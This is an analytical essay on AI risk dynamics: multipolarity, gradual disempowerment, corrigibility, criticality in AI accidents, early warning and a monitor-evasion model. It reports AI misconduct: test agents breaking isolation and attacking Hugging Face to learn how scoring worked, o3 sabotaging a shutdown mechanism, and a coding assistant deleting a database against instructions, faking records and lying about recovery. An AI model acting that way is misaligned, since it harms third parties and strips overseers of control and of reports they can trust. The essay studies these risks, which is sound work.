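In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that several competing AI systems are more likely than one dominant system. He expects rivals to catch up before anyone can pull far ahead, because intelligence has diminishing returns, hardware has physical limits and the gaps between developers are narrow. Weaker systems could also form coalitions against the leader. If capabilities add up, two rivals could together match a leader 1.9 times as capable as either of them, but it would take eight to match a leader 7.3 times as capable.

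Supporters of the hypothesis reply that such alliances are unstable, because members benefit from cooperating only while each has some lasting advantage over the others. This may be true of AI systems whose abilities can grow without limit, but it doesn't follow that a single winner will emerge. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* agrees that rapid shifts of power between countries can't last long, yet lists three kinds of stable outcome: one dominant power, several powers, and existential catastrophe. On that view, a singleton would be one of several attractors.

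Supporters also point out that our ancestors outcompeted every other human species, which is some evidence that a more capable group can displace the rest. But the winners never united under one government or agreed on one goal, so the example is poor evidence that competition ends in a singleton.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a dominant AI or a sudden advance. They assume that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who become customers by spending their wages. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

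Their second premise is that competition will remove this dependence. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, companies and states that insist on using people will fall behind. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people's interests, even if each AI system does what its owner asks. Finally, they argue that the losses reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and culture. They expect the result to be effectively irreversible.

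The state variable is human influence over society, which has no single measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They leave open where any tipping points lie.

Their best existing evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But even these governments need people to run the state and staff the security forces, so rentier states can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody. Past automation can't show this either, because labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

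*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this process would concentrate power rather than take it from everyone. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who own capital. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The few leaders of the main states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate. The post guesses that, if researchers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

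This is a strong objection to the claim that nobody would be in control. It is less reassuring for everyone outside the small group that keeps power, and the post accepts that competition could disempower most people without anyone deliberately seizing power.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argues that people tend to rescue one institution by relying on another. They expect the state to redistribute income and democratic culture to keep the state honest, although both have depended on people being useful. If the economy, the state and culture each had an independent 30% chance of failing people, the chance of all three failing would be 2.7%. If they failed for the same reason, it could be as high as 30%. Redistribution could also worsen the problem by giving the state economic leverage over its citizens.

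Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios leave out the opposing feedback from political movements, strikes and institutions. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in England in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived but thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better able to organise.

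Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they think AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress it. The crux is therefore whether people's power to resist declines along with their usefulness. To see why this matters, let h be human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Competition wears it away at a rate p, and people try to win it back. Two simple possibilities are

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = g(1-h) - p \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = gh(1-h) - p$$

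Loss of control is an attractor only in the second equation, where people need influence to regain influence. In the first, they can resist equally well however little influence they have left. With g = 0.4 and p = 0.06 per year, the first equation brings h back to 0.85 from any starting point. The second has a stable state at about 0.82, but if h ever falls below about 0.18, it continues down to zero.

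Strikes fit the second equation because they depend on employers needing workers. Elections may be closer to the first if officials respect the results. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how becoming less useful affects people's power to resist AI.

Even in the second equation, policy can change the outcome by changing p. If fiercer competition raises p to 0.12, the stable state at 0.82 disappears and h starts to fall, reaching 0.18 after about 21 years. Returning p to 0.06 at any point before then would let people recover. This supports another argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that a gradual problem gives us time to understand and respond to it. But the decline is slowest around the halfway point, at only 0.02 a year, so the problem might look least urgent when people have already lost half of their influence.

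Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, requiring human oversight of important decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade rules that cost them more money. A country that adopts strict rules alone could also fall behind its rivals. Jedlička thinks countries will diverge because their institutions differ, and that the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses. Such differences could preserve human influence in some places, or they could pressure other countries to move as fast as the least careful ones.

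### Small harms and a final shock

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* groups gradual disempowerment with the accumulation of smaller AI harms as one route to "gradual loss of control". But gradual disempowerment could happen while the economy grows and nothing dramatic goes wrong, whereas in the accumulative argument the harms end in a collapse.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, assumes that AI will cause many local harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and job losses. These harms spread between economic, political and military systems and make each other worse. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and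 governments can't coordinate a response because AI-generated disinformation has destroyed public trust.

Here the state variable is resilience, which institutions restore by repairing damage. We can reuse the second equation, with h as resilience and p as the rate at which AI causes damage. Raising p from 0.06 to 0.09 lowers the stable level from 0.82 to 0.66 and raises the boundary from 0.18 to 0.34. A sudden loss of 0.32 would then cause collapse, compared with 0.63 before. If institutions could repair damage equally well however weak they became, as in the first equation, society would recover from any single shock. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on damage weakening the capacity for repair, not just accumulating.

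She gives plausible reasons for this but no measurements. She leaves estimating critical thresholds to other work, and says researchers still need to develop dynamic models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which started in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. Connections between countries can also speed up recovery by letting less affected regions send help.

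Jedlička complains that these scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, contain only reinforcing feedback. This overstates the problem, because her schematic chart of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and she asks when opposing feedback would no longer be strong enough. But she says little about organised opposition, which might repair some of the damage or might be the final shock. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could alone cause a sudden social rupture, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

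Collapse would be the absorbing state in this argument, and nothing needs to pull society towards it until the shock comes.

### Could correctable AI be an attractor?

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that points in the opposite direction. He argues that AI systems will generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences will tend to persist or get worse. A corrigible AI, which accepts correction and helps people to correct it, would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understood those preferences imperfectly, it would know that the overseer wanted a better understanding. Developers would therefore only have to get close enough for the AI to help with the rest.

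The state variable is the error, meaning the distance between what the AI tries to do and what its overseer wants. In a hypothetical example, each new version adds an error of 0.05, and the overseer and the AI together remove half of the error inherited from the previous version. If the first version has an error of 0.4, the next three have errors of 0.25, 0.175 and about 0.14, and the error settles at 0.1. Without correction, it would grow by 0.05 with every version.

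The main objection is that people can correct only the errors they find. Nobody has a reliable way to measure corrigibility, and an AI might appear cooperative while its motives changed. The basin could also be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Engineers can fix almost any mistake in a space probe's software by radio, for example, but one update that broke the software controlling the radio would end all further correction. Christiano's defenders could reply that a corrigible AI, unlike the probe, would try to warn its overseers before they installed such an update. That reply holds only if the AI recognises the danger and is still corrigible.

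*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows formally how developers might build in this willingness by removing an AI's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its current goal and 4 if it accepts an update. It would normally try to prevent the update. Under the transformation, the AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent the update without penalty, and receives that amount if it accepts, so it has nothing to gain from resisting. The method also extends to any new AI systems that the first one creates, and it worked in two experiments in simple grid-based worlds.

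In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves a related result for the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether an AI lets a person turn it off. His design ranks the AI's assigned task below deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, being truthful and avoiding large side effects, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh any of these.

These results are evidence that corrigible goals are possible, at least in simple settings. They don't show that an AI which is only roughly corrigible becomes more so, which is what a basin of attraction requires. To test that, researchers could give AI systems small flaws in their willingness to be corrected, let each system help train its successor under human supervision, and measure whether the successor's flaws are smaller. Repeating this with larger initial flaws would show how wide the basin is.

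Even if Christiano is right about the basin, people could still lose control, because a system can have more than one attractor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests two possible basins for AI that works on alignment. In one, AI is aligned enough to help make its successors better aligned, and they do the same for theirs. In the other, AI is less aligned, makes little progress on alignment, and may sabotage the work. Nobody knows where the boundary is, or which side the first systems to do most of this research will be on.

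Corrigibility also doesn't specify who corrects the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* points out that the most capable AI will probably come from a powerful company or government, rather than being a system that each person owns and directs. If that institution no longer needs the public's labour or consent, its AI could accept every correction from the institution while everyone else loses control.

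## Do AI accidents show self-organised criticality?

In arguments about AI risk, a "critical state" usually means one in which a small fault could set off a disaster of any size. Self-organised criticality is a theory of how a system could reach such a state by itself. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced it in 1987 with a model of a sandpile.

### The sandpile

In the usual version of the model, each square of a grid can hold up to three grains of sand. Each step adds one grain to a random square. A square that reaches four grains topples, passing one to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that already had three then topples too, and so on. Grains that cross the edge leave the grid. The next step begins once the toppling has stopped.

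On an empty grid, most grains stay where they land. As the grid fills up, more squares hold three grains, so avalanches spread further and carry more sand over the edge. Eventually, when the squares hold an average of about 2.1 grains each, the grid loses sand as fast as it gains it. From then on, each new grain might stay where it lands or start an avalanche across most of the grid.

The sandpile grid stays near its critical state without anyone tuning it. If you remove some sand, avalanches shrink and the sand builds up again, and if you add too much, large avalanches carry the surplus away. At a fold, by contrast, the system tips because an outside condition has passed a particular value. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, the build-up ends in an irreversible collapse, so society has no critical state to return to.

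The sandpile model needs sand to arrive slowly, squares that hold it until they reach a threshold, and avalanches that finish before the next grain lands. For AI accidents, one possible equivalent of sand is the access that companies give to AI agents. Companies might add a little access each week while nothing goes wrong, then withdraw some after a serious accident. But the system never reaches the critical level if companies fix problems before accidents happen, and it goes past that level if they keep adding access regardless of accidents.

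If AI accidents showed self-organised criticality, safeguards that prevent only small accidents could make larger ones more likely. That would be a surprising and important result, so the theory needs good evidence.

### How far does one failure spread?

Suppose each failure triggers m others on average. The first failure leads to m more, which lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is

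$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

The last two columns below also assume that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

| m | Average total | Failures that trigger no others | Cascades of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 7% |

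If each failure triggers m further failures on average, raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large, but the typical cascade stays about the same size. A long run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that m is low.

The formula assumes that cascades don't overlap. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) tested the formula in a simulation of residents who move when too few of their neighbours are like them. It was accurate to within about 15% when few residents reacted to a neighbour's departure. When more reacted, it predicted cascades about twice as large as those in the simulation, probably because the cascades overlapped.

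At m = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law, so the chance of a cascade of at least size x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. But a system with m near 1 isn't necessarily self-organised, because someone may have set m. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors that spread between AI agents. In the simplest case, each agent has k neighbours, passes an error to each of them at rate β and corrects its own errors at rate δ. Errors initially spread if βk/δ is above 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, errors die out if the network's designer gives each agent four neighbours and spread if the designer gives each agent six.

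*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates how a post spreads among 1,000 agents. As the initial number of sharers increases, the final number rises gradually if agents have two connections on average, but jumps if they have five. Here too the experimenters set the number of connections, and agents can't undo their decision to share, so nothing would bring the network back to a critical state.

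### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Many researchers have treated such a line as a sign of self-organised criticality, but other distributions can look almost as straight.

Suppose accident sizes follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), with a median of 1 and about two-thirds of accidents within a factor of 7.4 of it. For sizes between 10 and 100, a straight line on logarithmic axes fits the chance of an accident exceeding a given size with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Extended to size 10,000, the line predicts about 40 times too many accidents above that size.

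Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009) therefore advises against identifying a power law by how well a straight line fits a log-log plot. They estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, use simulated data to check whether a power law is plausible, and compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal. They applied these tests to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, and could rule out a power law for some of them. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) relies on the weaker straight-line test, reporting an R² of 0.977 for accidents across private industry.

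Even a genuine power law can arise without self-organised criticality. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the chance of a data breach exposing at least V identities falls roughly as V^−0.7. They attribute this to the sizes of organisations. The number of organisations of at least size S is roughly proportional to 1/S, and the largest possible breach grows as S^1.3. If breaches in general grew at that rate, the chance of exceeding V would fall as V^(−1/1.3), or about V^−0.77, without any cascade. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) reproduces the pattern of deaths in plane crashes from the capacities of aircraft and simple assumptions about chance. AI products also differ widely in how many people use them, so the harm from their faults could vary just as much even if no fault spread.

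In 1999, Carlson and Doyle described how power laws can also arise in systems that people design to resist known failures. A forest manager with a limited budget puts most firebreaks where sparks are common. Fires there stay small, but a spark in an unexpected place can start a fire that burns a huge area. AI developers could produce the same pattern by preventing the failures they know about and leaving their systems exposed to others. The remedy would then be better design, and the improved system wouldn't drift back to its earlier state as a sandpile does.

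### Has anyone measured the sizes of AI accidents?

No one seems to have published a fit of the distribution of harm from AI accidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news reports by incident, but the number of reports measures attention rather than harm. A celebrity deepfake can get far more coverage than a costly fraud.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). The tracker's severity ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of a set of about 75 self-driving car incidents were rated negligible or minor. That leaves about three from which to estimate how common large incidents are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) forecasts that losses from AI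 agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare disasters dominating the total.

Research on nuclear power provides an example of better data. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) fits a power law to the dollar losses from 125 incidents between 1957 and 2011. For losses above about $30 million, the exponent stays near 0.7 in each of five periods. A similar study of AI would need losses in a common unit, a complete record of incidents above some size, and the amount of AI use in each period. To test for self-organised criticality, researchers would also need to know which failures triggered which, whether pressure builds up between large accidents, and whether the same pattern returns after safety rules change.

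Researchers could measure m by experiment in a system of AI agents. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) does this in a simulation by running two copies that differ in one agent and counting how many more agents start to differ at each step. On cascades with a known m, the estimates were off by at most 0.035 on average. An error that small matters when m is close to 1, because an estimate of 0.95 could mean an average cascade of anywhere from 12 to 67 failures.

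Two studies have fitted distributions to the sizes of events inside AI systems, though not to the sizes of accidents. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, tracked the gap between an agent's picture of a long task and the true state of the task. They counted an unbroken run of large errors as an avalanche. In customer-service tasks, a lognormal and a truncated power law, which falls faster at large sizes, both fitted the avalanche sizes better than a pure power law. Part of the pattern also appears in a much simpler model, where an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong for a while.

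Song and Cai made failures rise sharply by adding stress to a puzzle. But self-organised criticality requires stress to build up on its own, and the stress that arose naturally in customer service predicted later errors only modestly, no better than the difficulty of the task did. Song and Cai use the terms of self-organised criticality throughout, but conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

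*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) has better statistics. It analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, using the methods of Clauset and colleagues. Each cascade consisted of all the work that followed from one initial claim, and the largest contained 1,320 steps. A truncated power law fitted better than either a lognormal or a pure power law. Venkatesh and Cui attribute this to agents preferring to build on claims that already have a lot of attention. They also describe the teams as operating near criticality, but such a preference can produce heavy tails without any build-up and release of pressure. Large cascades weren't necessarily accidents, although 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed.

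### The "Survival Game"

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, apply self-organised criticality to the difficulty of human tasks. Their "Survival Game" counts how many wrong answers an AI system gives before it finds the right one. On language tasks, the counts between 10 and 100 lie close to a straight line on a log-log chart, with an R² near 1. The lognormal also passes this test over the same narrow range.

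Zhan and colleagues explain the line by comparing questions to a sandpile, where a small change to a question is the added grain and the resulting change in the correct answer is the avalanche. For example, they say a minor detail can decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. This shows that answers are sensitive near a boundary, which is common, but not that anything builds up from one question to the next or that the questions return to a critical state after a disturbance. Zhan and colleagues also simulate a sandpile and get a power law, but two processes can produce similar curves for different reasons.

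A mixture of easy and hard questions would be enough. Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of answering a given question correctly on each attempt, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 across questions. The chance of at least n failures is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For large n, this is a power law. One question in 101 takes at least 100 failures, even though no question affects any other.

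### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

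Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat. If 1,200 agents had each independently had a 58% chance of joining the attack, about 700 would have joined without influencing one another.

But the agents did influence each other. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of the assignments on their shared message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. After one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds left other projects to join in. The agents coordinated by sharing plans and taking on roles, whereas a square in a sandpile model topples only because of its load.

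The attack also spread like a cascade, but probably not a critical one. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined. In a critical state, most disturbances die out early, so near-universal participation looks more like a system far above the threshold for spreading that ran out of agents. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs stopped at once, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. It therefore didn't end by releasing built-up pressure either.

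A single event can't establish a critical state, because criticality concerns how often events of each size occur. Estimating m from one event is also misleading. If one agent started a cascade that reached 700 agents in total, the first agent and those that followed triggered 699 more between them, an average of 0.999 each. Any large cascade that has ended gives an estimate close to 1, whatever the true value of m.

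Researchers would also need to count the attempts that stayed small. METR mentions that agents had set up another message board about five hours earlier but used it far less. OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May. Records of how many agents joined each board would show whether most attempts stayed small.

OpenAI could separate the causes by repeating the test with solvable tasks, with no way for the agents to communicate, or without the agents that did most of the organising. OpenAI told METR that the main model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so an exact repeat may be impossible, but other models could take its place. Developers should focus more on finding flaws that many agents share if solvable tasks prevented the attack, and more on isolating agents if cutting communication prevented it.

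## Would a tipping point give warning?

A system near a fold takes longer to recover from small, routine disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists call this critical slowing down. These disturbances can therefore reveal more about how close a system is to tipping than a single incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, which reveals little. If some part of AI development also recovered more slowly near a fold, people might detect the fold before reaching it.

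### Why recovery slows down

Take the equation dx/dt = a + x − x³ again, with x resting at a stable value x\*. If something pushes x a small distance u away, that distance shrinks according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(3x_*^2 - 1)\,u$$

When a = 0, x\* is −1 and the bracket equals 2. At the fold, x\* is about −0.58 and the bracket is zero, so almost nothing pulls x back.

Slower recovery also affects ordinary measurements. Disturbances fade less before new ones arrive, so they accumulate and the variance of x rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely. The table assumes small random disturbances of constant strength and a measurement every half time unit.

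| a | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance, relative to a = 0 | Correlation between successive measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.91 |

Recovery slows mostly near the fold. At a = 0.3, the system is 78% of the way there, but recovery takes only 2.3 times as long as at the start. Recovery time then grows by another factor of 4.5 by the time a reaches 0.38.

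### Evidence from lakes and the climate

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues made these signals widely known in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Some of the evidence came from a 2008 study in which Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found that fluctuations slowed down before all eight of the ancient abrupt climate shifts they examined.

An experiment by Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), is more convincing. They gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

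Past climate shifts are weaker evidence because researchers chose them for having tipped. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and found that the usual statistics gave too many false positives. They explain that when random disturbances happen to carry a system over a boundary, the record just before often shows a slow drift, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. A fair test would also include similar systems that didn't tip.

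False alarms have other causes. Variance rises if the disturbances get larger, and correlation rises if each disturbance lasts longer. Recovery can also slow in a system with only one stable state. In dx/dt = −kx, for example, lowering k slows recovery without bringing any jump closer.

The signals can also fail to appear before real tipping. If a stays at 0 and one large shock pushes x over the boundary, recovery never slows beforehand. Tipping by speed gives a warning only in some cases. In the earlier example with m = 1, the rate of recovery towards the moving resting point is 2√(1 − v), so it falls from 2 to 1 as v rises from 0 to 0.75. But if v jumps straight from 0 to 1.01, there is no slowdown to observe beforehand.

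Even a real warning signal may not give a useful date for the tipping point. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a prediction that the Atlantic's overturning circulation would collapse this century. Its estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions.

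### Does anything in AI have a stable state to watch?

To use critical slowing down, researchers need a quantity that has a stable state, regular small disturbances and many measurements. AI capability doesn't qualify, because the main records of it keep rising. Human influence over society might have a stable state, but it would probably recover too slowly for the method to be useful. In the earlier illustrative model, people take 2.7 years to win back half of a small loss of influence when competition is at 0.06, and 5.5 years when it is at 0.09. Researchers would need many decades of data to notice the difference.

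A small institution is a better candidate. A code-review team might normally catch 80% of planted errors, catch fewer in busy weeks and then recover. Researchers could measure the catch rate every week, but distinguishing a correlation of 0.37 from one of 0.65 takes roughly 100 measurements at each level, or nearly four years in total. The team would probably change its AI tools several times in that period, and each change could alter the statistics for reasons unrelated to a tipping point.

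Some collapses wouldn't give this signal. In the simplified version of Li and Lu's oversight model, oversight returns to 12 bits at the same rate whether the need is 6 bits or 11.9. Once the need passes 12, oversight collapses without its recovery slowing first, because erosion starts all at once. A stress test that temporarily increases the team's workload would give better warning, since it measures how much spare capacity is left.

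### When the date itself is random

Self-accelerating growth has no stable state to lose, so critical slowing down can't warn of it. AI research could pass the feedback threshold without any visible break. The remaining option is to look for acceleration in the growth itself.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long that would take in a simple model. The model starts from the feedback equation, in which the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A to the power L − B, but replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. In the main version, each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, 1 + h. With L = 1.40 and B = 1.01, the exponent is 0.39, so each 10% improvement (h = 0.1) raises the average rate at which improvements arrive by 3.8%.

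If r is above 1, the model reaches a singularity with probability 1, and if r is 1 or less, it never does. This is true even if the improvements vary randomly in size, as long as they are all positive and independent, so a lucky or unlucky run of discoveries can't move research across the threshold.

But randomness does turn the date of the singularity into a distribution. Li and colleagues set the initial growth rate to one doubling every 4.5 months, which puts the singularity at 16.7 months if progress is smooth. (The earlier figure of 19 months assumes that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, without speeding up on the way.)

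| Size of each improvement | Average date of singularity | 5–95% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

The date of a tipping point is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small improvements, because their random delays mostly cancel out. It is harder to predict if progress consists of a few large ones, since a single long delay can push the date back.

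Forecasts of the date become more precise in absolute terms as it approaches, but their uncertainty relative to the time remaining stays the same. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected time remaining. This is because each doubling shortens all the later waits by the same proportion on average, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the original. The 5–95% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected time remaining is 19 months, and 0.85 to 2.8 months when it is 1.7 months.

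This means plans should depend on the current pace of progress, not on a calendar date. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the doubling version, it has to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. The model starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late to reach 95%, and a government that started immediately would have an 86% chance of being ready in time.

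All of this assumes that r is known. Li and colleagues also tried an illustrative range of values for r, based on Chan and colleagues' 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. When r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits are longer than five years and 7% are longer than ten. If r could be very close to 1, the average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to arrive eventually.

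### How many improvements reveal acceleration?

Suppose an observer sees every improvement and has to decide between two possibilities: improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate, or each one speeds up the next. Li and colleagues show that, for small improvements, the number the observer needs is approximately

$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\, l^{-2/3}$$

Here z depends on the acceptable chance of error. It is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability, so it is about 1.645 for 5%. The other quantity, l, is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement:

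$$l = (L-B)\ln(1+h)$$

For improvements of 10% each, l = 0.39 × ln 1.1, or about 0.037. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing real acceleration, the formula gives about 29 improvements, while the exact answer is 30.

The powers in the formula come from summing the evidence over successive waits. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has changed by kl. The evidence from each wait is proportional to the square of that change, so the total after n improvements is proportional to l²n³. Late improvements are therefore much more informative than early ones, and an observer can't learn much by watching the start closely.

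By the time the observer has seen 30 improvements of 10% each, software is 17 times as good as at the start and improving three times as fast. On average, 5.6 months remain. The observer would detect the acceleration sooner if the improvements were smaller, because more of them would occur in the same time.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the problem easy. The observer knows the baseline rate and the size of l, knows that any acceleration began with the first improvement, and makes only one decision. If the baseline rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to rise by a factor of about 1.59, to about 46, which would leave about three months. They haven't proved this. If l is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect.

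The record of improvements that observers see also contains errors. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model in October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. An observer who counts results before anyone has checked them may mistake faster publication for faster progress.

Even with a 5% error rate, half of the alarms will be false if only one in twenty of the periods tested contains real acceleration. Checking again after every improvement would produce more false alarms unless the observer used a stricter test.

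Li and colleagues say their results aren't a forecast of AI development. The model leaves out shortages of chips and data, and nobody knows how to measure h. In the model, every improvement also speeds up research immediately, without the minimum generation time that would rule out a singularity.

If developers keep half of the automated workforce on overseeing AI instead of improving it, the smooth model takes 2.6 times as long to reach its singularity. To prevent the singularity, the share has to keep rising, to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Even then, oversight might not keep up.

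### Looking for warning signs in behaviour

Another approach is to watch for loss of control directly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. It proposes looking for evidence of seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

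The method has warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several incidents, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed and corrections no longer work.

This approach doesn't require a stable state, a long record or a theory of how control is lost. It also uses existing evidence, such as an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. However, the levels mostly describe what has already happened. Level 1 could come years before any loss of control, which might never follow, and Level 4 comes only after harm has occurred.

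Some cases are also hard to classify. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and their summary of Level 4 includes cases that combine three. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which fits Level 1, but it harmed a real company.

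Incident counts also rise when people use AI more. If usage doubles and AI misbehaves just as often per task, incidents double too. The levels would be more informative if they used incidents per task and if people put the same effort into finding incidents each year.

### A model of who builds the next AI

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, attempts a forecast. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct and tends to produce more uncooperative work. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

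People and cooperative AI build tools to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI finds ways to evade them. AI also becomes harder to monitor as it grows more complex. If m stands for the detection tools, e for everything that escapes them and q for the uncooperative share, then

$$\text{observed misbehaviour} = \frac{m}{m+e}\,q$$

An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that 5% of the work is uncooperative and monitors catch half of it, or that 25% is uncooperative and monitors catch a tenth of it.

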